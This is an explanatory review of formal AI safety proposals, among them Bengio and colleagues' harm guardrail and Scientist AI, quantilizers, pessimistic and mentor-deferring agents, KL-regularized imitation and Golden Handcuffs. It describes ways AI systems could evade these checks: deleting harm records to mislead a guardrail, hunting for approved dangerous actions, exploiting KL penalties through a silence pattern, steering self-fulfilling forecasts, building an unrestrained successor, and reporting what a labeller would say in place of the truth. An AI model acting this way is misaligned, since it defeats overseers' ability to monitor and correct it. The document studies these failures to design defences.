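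In a separate test without a guardrail or deaths, the highest prediction in the set matched or exceeded the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, at least for larger values of α. However, these successes came mostly from fairly safe arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

Agents died even under the cheating guardrail, which has perfect knowledge, because risk accumulates over repeated actions. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying. Keeping the risk for a whole episode below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per step. A limit on the risk of each action is therefore not enough for a system that acts thousands of times a day, unless the limit is extremely low.

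### Harm and the record of harm

The theorem also assumes that the true theory generated the data, which can fail if the data include reports of harm. Suppose two theories differ only in what the harm variable means. It is 1 in the first theory when harm has *occurred*, and in the second when someone or something has *recorded* harm. While the recording process works, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. The example of the box and the camera showed the same problem with reward.

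If the agent then does harm and tampers with the record, the evidence favors the wrong theory. Suppose the theory about actual harm has a posterior of 1/3 and the theory about records has 2/3. The agent causes an accident and deletes the report, so the record shows "no harm". That observation had only a 1% chance under the theory about actual harm, but nearly 100% under the theory about records, which accounts for the deletion. The posterior of the theory about actual harm falls from 33% to about 0.5%. With α at 0.04, the guardrail would drop this theory and might approve an action that causes another accident, as long as the agent could hide it.

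The guardrail can still prevent the first act of tampering. It uses the highest prediction of harm from any theory in the set, so the theory about actual harm only has to stay in the set, even if another theory is more probable. Bengio and colleagues show that both theories remain in the set until the recording process fails, with a probability that approaches 1 as α approaches 0. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block each attempt before it succeeds. This works only if the record has never failed before, even by accident. It also requires an α so small that overcaution becomes a serious problem.

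### Calculating the ceiling

The theorem assumes the posteriors are known, but no real system could calculate them exactly for a rich set of theories. A complete theory of the world would also be too large to work with. Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong. They expect designers to describe harm in ordinary language, so the system would also have to consider several precise interpretations of it.

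They suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors, so that most of the computation happens before the system is used. Bengio points out that these estimates can improve with more computing power even if the data stay the same. More computing power could therefore tighten the safety bound, whereas in many scenarios of AI catastrophe it makes the system more dangerous.

The estimates would still contain errors, but later work in statistics shows how to keep some of those errors from weakening the guarantee. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) has the system predict each observation before seeing it, using any method, such as a rough approximation of the posterior or a handful of sampled theories. The system then keeps every theory that assigned the full record at least δ times the probability that the running predictions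 assigned it. If the predictions assigned the record a probability of one in a million and δ is 1/20, the cutoff is one in 20 million. Worse predictions usually lower the cutoff, so more theories are kept, but the chance of excluding the true one is still at most δ.

This means a poor approximation makes the guardrail less useful rather than dangerous, which is the better way for it to fail. But the system must still calculate how well each theory fits the record. With an exact posterior, the method gives the same set as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's, so it also keeps the lamp theory.

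It is also hard to find the theory in the set that predicts the greatest risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating their set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. In an earlier essay, Bengio proposed training a network to generate theories under which the proposed action does harm, and then checking whether any of them is plausible. If the search finds no plausible theory of harm, that is reassuring only if the search was thorough. A mathematical proof that no such theory exists would be better, and Bengio's collaborator David Dalrymple has proposed trying to find one.

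Errors matter more when an agent is choosing the actions. The exact ceiling holds for all possible actions at once, so no choice of action can evade it, but an estimated ceiling has no such guarantee. If the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action in 10,000, an agent that considers a million dangerous actions will find about 100 that the guardrail approves. Bengio and colleagues ask how to keep the agent from learning to find these errors, and leave the question open.

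The guardrail in a 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, which a later section examines, uses a single averaged estimate of how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm, compared with withholding it. Averaging is much easier to compute than a search for the most alarming theory, but it can hide a serious warning. In the four-theory example, C predicts a 50% chance of harm but adds only four percentage points to the average.

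*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving a world model's predictions more influence in a guardrail did not steadily make language-model agents safer. Using the predictions to constrain agents' actions sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied across models and environments. Constraining actions this way also required much more computation and could reduce the number of tasks completed. These guardrails didn't calculate the highest risk across a set of plausible theories, so the results don't directly test Bengio and colleagues' ceiling.

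## Can an agent be proved to avoid dangerous actions that its mentors avoid?

The guardrail in the previous section needs a definition of harm. Another approach avoids defining harm by using the behaviour of trusted people as the standard. If no trusted operator would open a dam's floodgates to win a bet, an agent that stays close enough to what operators do won't either, even if nobody thought to forbid it. The challenge is to keep this protection while letting the agent outperform the people it learns from.

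### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, a compromise between copying people and maximizing utility. It starts with a trusted distribution D over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action from that part at random. To illustrate the danger Taylor had in mind, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

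Keeping a fraction q of the distribution and rescaling it multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the utility function leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose human traders choose a plan that would crash the market one time in 10,000, and a crash costs 1 million. Their expected hidden cost is 100. In the worst case, the plans that cause crashes are also the most profitable. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then chooses such a plan one time in 1,000, for an expected cost of 1,000. With q = 0.01, the expected cost is 10,000. A maximizer would choose such a plan every time, at a cost of 1 million.

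Taylor also proved that any strategy with higher expected utility makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D. The essay *when to use quantilization* points out that an agent that instead maximizes utility plus a bonus for humanlike actions tends to settle on a single action, which might do enormous harm that its utility function doesn't measure.

The bound requires that hidden costs are never negative. Suppose half of the traders' plans have a hidden cost of 10 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 10. The average hidden cost is zero, but a quantilizer that keeps only the costly half has an expected cost of 10. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden costs and benefits can both be unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

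Carey also tested quantilizers in three games where the reward was a poor substitute for the real aim. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to hop forward earned reward for leaning forward, and a conventional reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than conventional agents in all three games, but substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q at 0.01. In a pinball game, the only one where the theorem applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation, perhaps because they had to learn the trusted distribution from examples.

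Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. An agent that quantilizes ten decisions separately, with q at 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as under D. Quantilizing over whole policies avoids this, but it requires a trusted distribution over them.

### The pessimistic agent

A quantilizer also needs good estimates of each action's consequences. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that starts without knowing how the world works or how its mentor behaves. It ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models.

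Suppose models A, B and C have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. A routine plan is worth 0.6 under all three, while a new plan is worth 0.9 under A, 0.8 under B and 0 under C. With β at 0.95, the agent considers only A and B, so the new plan's worst case is 0.8 and the agent chooses it. With β at 0.97, the agent also considers C, so the new plan's worst case falls to 0 and the agent chooses the routine plan.

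An agent this cautious might never discover anything, so the mentor does the exploring. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates the mentor's expected reward under those models. The agent defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

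Cohen and Hutter proved two main results, assuming that the true world model and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses:

- **Performance.** With probability 1, the agent's expected reward from its current situation eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of deferring approaches zero.
- **Safety.** For any event E that is simple enough for the agent's world models to detect, the probability that the agent never causes E before it has happened at least once is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w.

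Here w is the prior weight of a "doomsday twin", a world model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before E happens, the evidence can't distinguish the twin from the true model, so the ratio of their posteriors stays fixed. As the previous section showed, the true model's posterior probably never falls far below its prior, so neither does the twin's. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always considers the twin, so the worst-case reward for any action that causes E is zero. The agent then does something else or defers to the mentor. If w is one in a million and β is 1 − 10⁻⁸, the guarantee holds with probability at least 99%.

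The lamp theory that made the guardrail in the previous section overcautious is a twin of this kind. Such theories are useful to Cohen and Hutter because the prior already includes a twin for every sufficiently simple event, so the designer doesn't have to list the dangers.

The performance result gives no rate, and the safety result doesn't make the agent behave like its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to favour heads. However pessimistic the agent is, an observer testing the choices for bias will eventually become 99% sure that the coin is unfair. This would probably never happen if the mentor made all the choices. For a very pessimistic agent that can detect this event, the theorem implies that the mentor usually makes the choice that convinces the observer. So the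 agent can create a situation where an ordinary action by the mentor completes an event that the mentor alone would probably never have caused.

### Imitation that asks for help

The pessimistic agent still pursues reward, which may be the wrong goal. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, removes the reward. Its agent only tries to imitate a human demonstrator, and it keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. If the models assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability.

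Suppose one model gives a left turn a probability of 0.7 and a right turn 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The agent turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2. As long as the true model is in the set, the agent is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator is to choose it.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested this on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There were about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Clients left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

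The theorems are much weaker than this result suggests. They prove that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step, over all time, has a finite expected value, so asking becomes rare. But if there are two actions, the true model has a prior of 1/1,000, and the designer wants 95% confidence that the true model always stays in the set, the bound on this expected sum is about 4 × 10¹⁷. The agent could ask at every step for longer than any practical system will run and still satisfy that bound.

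Another theorem shows that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. With the same numbers, the theorem gives no information about an event unless the demonstrator's chance of causing it is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether better bounds are possible. They also acknowledge that no computer model is likely to match a real person exactly, so realizability fails in many settings.

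### Staying close to an ordinary imitator

Developers often train a language model to imitate human text, and then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward while penalizing it for moving too far from the original model. The penalty usually depends on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new policy π and the imitator b:

KL(π, b) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/b(a))

This measures, in nats, how much evidence an observer watching π would gather on average that π, and not b, was choosing the actions. If π always does something that the imitator would do one time in 22,000, the observer gathers about 10 nats.

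If b were exactly the trusted person's policy, any action the person would never take would have an infinite penalty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this protection disappears if b is only a Bayesian imitation of the person. Suppose the person would never press a certain button, but the imitation's uncertainty leads it to assign a 1% chance to pressing it. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time matches the imitation exactly and so incurs no penalty, although its divergence from the person's policy is infinite.

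Their main theorem again pairs each model with a twin, but these are models of the demonstrator. The twin matches the original model until some new event happens and then pursues nearly maximal reward, so both fit the data equally well before the event. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator assigns it a probability of about one in a million. An agent can wait for the event and then switch to pursuing reward, for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats. The penalty doesn't depend on how long the agent then pursues reward or on how safe the demonstrator was.

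The number of extra bits depends on how simple the utility function and the new event are. It also includes the complexity of a number that combines the agent's target value with the imitator's past predictions, which is harder to estimate. More training data barely helps, because there are always simple events that have not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

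An experiment tested whether anything similar happens in practice. An agent was trained to play a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral served as both the student and the imitator. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and this score was the teacher's reward. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation.

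An empty reply counted as neutral, so it earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish a pattern in which the teacher and the student both said nothing. Continuing the pattern then used almost none of the budget. The agent also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it established the pattern only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 10-nat agent's about 85% of the time, and above the 20-nat agent's about 89% of the time.

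Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly responded with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from real teachers than from the imitator. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so limiting the average divergence per word can be misleading. These results support the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. They don't show that policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward.

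The proposed remedy is to measure a policy's divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help. That imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy diverges from the imitator at least as much as from the demonstrator. This replaces the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". But Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator. Using several neural networks instead of one might help, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same plausible hypothesis.

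### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen proposed a simpler way to make an agent cautious in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent maximizes expected discounted reward under the Solomonoff prior, as AIXI does, but it believes that rewards can range from −L to 1, where L is large, although its actual rewards are always between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new, like an employee whose high pay makes it hard to leave.

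One or more trusted mentors stand by, and the agent hands over control to them in two cases:

1. If its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. At random times, which become rarer, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer period so that the agent can learn from it.

Suppose the agent gives a probability of p to a permanent disaster, in which every future reward is −L. Its predicted value is then at most

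(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1) × p

This is −1 or lower if p is at least 2/(L + 1), which is 0.002 when L is 999. The agent avoids actions that carry that much risk, and if every action does, it has to hand over to a mentor.

The agent's fear of disaster comes from its prior, which contains a twin world model for every event that a program can recognize. The twin's predictions match the ordinary ones until the event happens, after which it predicts a reward of −L forever. Ebtekar and Cohen measure how new a situation is by its *stopping complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that point. The first time an agent emails the White House has a low stopping complexity if a short program can recognize such emails. Picking out an uneventful moment usually takes a longer program.

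Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes an event E from the history. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent never triggers E while it is maximizing reward unless a mentor has triggered it first. C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. Each extra bit in the event's description halves the weight of its twin, so L must double to keep the same protection. If C were 10, a 20-bit event would require an L of about 1.1 billion and a 21-bit event about 2.1 billion. For an event that takes 1,000 bits to describe, or 125 characters of text, L would have to be about 10³⁰⁴. A program that recognizes a real catastrophe from the agent's history alone could easily be longer than that.

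Unlike the pessimistic agent's guarantee, this one holds with certainty, and the required L doesn't depend on how complex the true world is. A single precedent from a mentor may not be enough to let the agent cause an event. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for that event, the event must have happened at least 36 times first. But if mentors often do something slightly harmful, the theorem doesn't stop the agent from doing it far more often, whereas a quantilizer could increase the probability of that action by a factor of at most 1/q.

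### How well the agent performs

Ebtekar and Cohen measure the agent's performance against the best mentor that it has a reasonable chance of selecting. For any small ε > 0, they prove that the expected number of steps, out of the first T, at which the agent falls short of that mentor by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). They describe this as regret of that order. Ignoring constants and ε, T^(2/3) is 1% of the steps when T is a million and 0.1% when T is a billion.

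The constants are enormous, however. With L at 999, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 20-bit true world model, one term in the underlying bound is about 10¹⁷, so the bound guarantees nothing about the first 10¹⁷ steps. The bound on the expected number of hand-overs for safety is about 1.4 million. The scheduled learning periods also become rare slowly. With the schedule in the proof, mentors would still choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about 26% around the billionth.

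This kind of regret, like the guarantees in the limit from the first section, doesn't count losses from earlier irreparable mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a stricter comparison, in which the agent and the mentor start from the same state and each faces the consequences of its own actions. The paper proves that the average regret per step and the rate of asking for help both approach zero.

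Their agent doesn't need a Solomonoff prior, but it needs to know which situations are similar so that it can apply what the mentor did in one situation to others like it. The mentor's policy must also belong to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) had shown in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent that doesn't constantly ask for help will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

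The 2025 regret bound grows roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million steps, this is about 530,000, ignoring constant factors. That is more than half the total reward available if the maximum reward per step is 1. Real situations may need far more dimensions.

### What Golden Handcuffs leaves unsolved

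No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because it uses the Solomonoff prior. Restricting the prior to events that a program can recognize quickly would make the agent computable, but still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it, but they have not yet tested the idea experimentally.

The agent also can't distinguish good unprecedented events from bad ones. If no mentor can cure a certain disease, the first recovery is unprecedented, and a large enough L blocks any action that the agent recognizes as causing it. Even reaching a round number of steps can look new, since a short program can halt at step one billion, so the agent might hand control to a mentor then for no good reason. More capable or adventurous mentors would give the agent more freedom, but someone would have to establish that they were safe, including in situations that the agent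 had created, which might be unlike any the mentors would have reached alone.

Most of the time, the agent plans as if it will never hand over control, much as an agent with utility indifference plans as if nobody will press its shutdown button. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust because the agent's own predictions trigger the hand-over, after which a mentor can redirect the agent or shut it down. But the agent might already have built a successor without the same restraint. Many mentors routinely write and run programs, so building a successor wouldn't necessarily count as a new event. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

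## Can a predictor be trained to have no goals of its own?

The agents in the previous section choose actions to gain reward, and mentors or pessimism limit what they do. Another approach is to build an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions. Early work, including a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, was mostly about how to contain an oracle that was already superintelligent and might have goals of its own.

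Even an oracle with no aim except accuracy could cause trouble, because predictions affect the world. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, by Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, a footballer who plays for Brazil has to forecast the World Cup. One way to be right is to predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. Armstrong proposed a *counterfactual oracle* to remove the incentive to make predictions come true. Now and then, a random event hides the oracle's answer from everyone. The oracle is rewarded for accuracy only on those occasions, because its answer can't have influenced the outcome.

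Bengio and colleagues go further in their 2025 Scientist AI proposal, which aims to train a system that never develops goals. The system would have a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. They would use it to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents and make research on superintelligent AI safer. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a mixture of intelligence, goals and the range of actions available to a system. They want as much intelligence as possible with very little of the other two. They compare such a system to a law of physics, which predicts where an apple will land regardless of who is sitting under the tree.

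The 2026 design, which comes with the safety theorem mentioned in the first section, centres on a neural network called the Predictor. It takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It keeps no memory between questions.

### Facts and claims

Most text records what people chose to say, so a network that learns to continue it may also learn to imitate its writers' goals and deceptions. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a network trained on it would tend to repeat them.

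Bengio and colleagues therefore rewrite the data before training, a step they call *contextualization*. They enter direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results as facts. They record everything else as a statement made by a particular source at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward is false, but the record that this claim appeared on the society's website in 2025 is true.

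The Predictor treats the truth of a claim as a hidden variable to estimate. A companion model, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for a record. Whenever someone has claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among these statements.

Suppose a compound has a prior probability of 0.1 of being toxic, and a laboratory would report it as toxic with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. After such a report, the posterior probability of toxicity is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47. If a thousand websites then copy the report without checking it, the posterior stays at 0.47, because they would have copied it whether or not it was true. But a network trained to continue text would become more likely to repeat the claim with each copy in its training data.

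Bengio and colleagues expect hidden facts to become central to the Predictor's explanations, since a single fact can explain what many people say in many languages. They assume this and support it with an informal argument. They also describe what contextualization has to achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

Training then moves the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior for this fixed dataset. The *loss* measures how far the Predictor is from that posterior and is zero only when the two agree on every question.

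### Training without feedback from the world

The training must also have *consequence-invariance*, meaning that it never selects a predictor based on the effects of its predictions. This rules out reinforcement learning from users' reactions. It also rules out releasing two versions of the Predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out better. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

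The formal definition uses symmetries. Let σ be a way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk. A marker moves along the number line, one step left or right each time. The probability of a step to the right equals the Predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling, so a predictor could steer the marker to +10 without being wrong, by forecasting a 3/4 chance of a right step whenever the marker is below +10 and a 1/4 chance whenever it is above.

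Swapping left and right is one of the permitted relabellings. For a marker at position z, invariance therefore requires

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

The steering predictor violates this, because it forecasts 3/4 at both +5 and −5. An invariant predictor that forecasts 3/4 at +5 must forecast 1/4 at −5, so any pull towards +10 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −10 on the other.

Even in the example, the equation does not rule out a predictor that always steers the marker back to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Few real outcomes have as neat a mirror image as +10 does, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how many useful symmetries exist in the real world.

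They also impose the requirement on the training process rather than on the Predictor itself, because a half-trained network will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Training must treat Q and its relabelled version σQ alike. It can still produce a predictor that steers to +10, but from a symmetric starting point it is equally likely to produce one that steers to −10. A separate argument is needed to show that both are unlikely.

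### Answers that change what they predict

A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank. To handle such cases, the Predictor learns to treat its own published answer as an outside intervention. The question becomes "What would the probability of failure be if the published answer were q?"

Suppose that publishing a 5% risk of a bank failing keeps its customers calm, so the risk stays at 5%, while publishing 90% starts a run and makes the risk 90%. Either forecast would be accurate. The Predictor supplies the probabilities for each possible answer, and ordinary computer code around it, called the *scaffold*, picks an answer by explicit criteria, such as a lower chance of harm. If no forecast would be accurate after publication, the scaffold can pick the one that comes closest. The system still influences what happens, but people can inspect the rule it uses to choose.

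Estimates of what would follow the other answers are hard to check, because people only see what happens after the answer the scaffold publishes. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accuracy of such estimates an open problem. The 2025 proposal would instead use predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. That removes the feedback, but a bank regulator may need a forecast that accounts for the effects of publishing it.

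The scaffold also applies the guardrail mentioned earlier, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α, compared with releasing nothing. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). In LawZero's example, someone asks whether a procedure will yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will, but a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds the answer.

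When the background risk is high, measuring risk in log-odds can let through larger increases in the probability of harm. An answer that raises the probability from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. With α at 0.5, the guardrail would block the answer that adds one percentage point and release the one that adds ten. The rule also depends on silence being safe, which it would not be if a hospital were relying on the system for a warning.

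### The safety theorem

As in the first section, a *dangerous* predictor is one that would raise the odds of harm past a set limit even behind its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar loss and define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are freshly initialized at random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

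The theorem holds at every step of training:

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To see why, suppose there are three bands and C_bad is 50.

| Loss | Chance that the trained predictor is in this band | Dangerous at initialization | Maximum dangerous after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 1 in a million | 50 in a million |
| Medium | 30% | 4 in a million | 200 in a million |
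| Low | 60% | 2 in a million | 100 in a million |

The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 125 in a million. The proof uses only the fact that a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, which here is 200 in a million, or C_bad × R_shell.

The theorem assumes only that C_bad is finite, but its bound is informative about safety only if C_bad is small compared with 1/R_shell. If C_bad is 250,000, for example, the proof still holds, but the bound is 1, which every probability satisfies.

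Training makes some rare abilities, such as translating French, vastly more common than they are among random networks. C_bad leaves out most of this effect because it compares trained networks with random ones that have the same loss. But a random network with a loss as low as a well-trained one's is so improbable that nobody could expect to find one to examine. Bengio and colleagues accept that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. They suggest searching narrow bands of loss for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

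### Would training find the dangerous predictors?

They expect C_bad to be small mainly because nothing in the training signal favors harm. The loss depends only on how well the Predictor matches the posterior for a fixed dataset. A dangerous predictor would have to stay accurate on most questions while making many mistakes that all promote the same harmful outcome. Training could favor such predictors only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something the training algorithm responds to.

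They give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 mistakes in the wrong direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even if C_bad were 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁰, the bound would be one in ten billion.

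This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A network's mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might misjudge all 10,000 exchanges. If 1% of the predictors in some band had this false belief, R_shell would be at least 1%, and a C_bad of 100 would make the bound useless. Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic misunderstanding would usually conflict with other evidence and so raise the loss. That seems right when the data can expose the misunderstanding. When the data can't expose it, the posterior may contain the same error, and the predictor then doesn't count as dangerous under the theorem.

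An appendix replaces the two constants with a more detailed bound on the dangerous fraction within a band:

exp(K + K₀ + ln N − d × Ψ)

Here d is roughly the number of questions on which predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rare as d grows. N is the number of harmful patterns, K₀ measures how far the initialization favors them, and K measures how much the training algorithm's signals, such as gradients, reveal about which predictors are dangerous. If d is a million and Ψ is 0.001, the final term is 1,000. The other three terms could then total 900 and the bound would still be e⁻¹⁰⁰. If Ψ is 0.0001, the final term is only 100, and the same 900 makes the bound useless. Bengio and colleagues note that this can happen if harmful errors barely affect the loss. They propose testing K by checking whether gradients predict which of the networks with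 similar loss are dangerous.

The safety argument does not have to rely on C_bad being small. As computing power increases, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and in the limit the system is safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. That condition also needs checking, because small risks accumulate over many answers, as they did over many steps in the bandit test.

Bengio and colleagues exclude human misuse, honest mistakes, hostile queries, rigged priors or datasets, interactions between several Predictors, and agents built on the Predictor.

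### Hostile hypotheses in the prior

The theorem judges safety by the posterior, so it doesn't rule out a fault in the posterior itself. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior may have such a fault. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in one of them. Those beings might work out that people elsewhere were using the prior to make important decisions. They could then arrange for their universe to output accurate predictions of our observations until a critical moment, and then a false prediction that serves their ends.

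Like the doomsday twin in the previous section, the hostile program matches the honest one until the critical moment, so their relative weights depend only on their lengths. If the hostile program is 10 bits longer, it has about 0.1% of their combined weight, and if it is 10 bits shorter, it has about 99.9%. Nobody knows which is shorter. The hostile program might be, because an honest one has to specify where in our universe the observations come from, which could take many bits, while the simulated beings could target whichever predictors matter most. Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits the total error over time, but a single error at the critical moment might be enough for the simulated beings to achieve their goal.

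According to the 2025 proposal, the prior will favor theories without hidden agendas. Christiano disputes this. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues add that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being a malicious agent itself. If such a model dominated, questions about the Predictor's explanations should reveal it. The model would also predict the harm the agent would do, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

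This reply works well for a villain inside the world that the Predictor is modelling, such as a hacker. It is weaker against Christiano's beings, who control the predictions themselves and could include a false forecast of "no harm". That forecast would enter the posterior, and the theorem would not rule it out. The design gives some protection by also requiring every future event to follow a causal mechanism that has already operated, so a theory can't simply change its laws on a chosen date. But the mechanism could still contain a clause for a situation that has never come up, as in the theory of the lamp that burns down the house.

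### Knowledge that the system doesn't report

In 2021 Christiano and two colleagues described the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train a system to report what it knows about things its trainers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally. It counts an answer as honest if that answer is the most probable one under the system's own model of the world.

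In one example from Friedl and colleagues, a system learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. All the labels are right. The system might learn to report whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These two policies give the same answers until the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prove that if training doesn't favor one equally capable system over another, it may produce the one that simulates the engineer. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, every fully capable system will simulate the engineer. The researchers say their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI.

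The theorem with perfect labels rules out certainty that a system is honest, but it doesn't show that an honest system is unlikely. Scientist AI's prior also favors simpler explanations. The result depends on whether the hidden variable "the bridge is sound" comes to mean that the bridge is sound or that an inspector would call it sound. Bengio and colleagues argue that the wrong meaning would do worse at explaining the full range of measurements and contradictory reports. A bridge that passes inspection and then collapses is evidence of this kind. Where nobody ever discovers the mistake, there may be no evidence to distinguish the two meanings.

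They consider the problem only partly solved, because a network may contain information that it can't express in words. They still expect training to discourage deception, because the Predictor has to assign a probability to each step of an explanation and is penalized when those probabilities are inconsistent.

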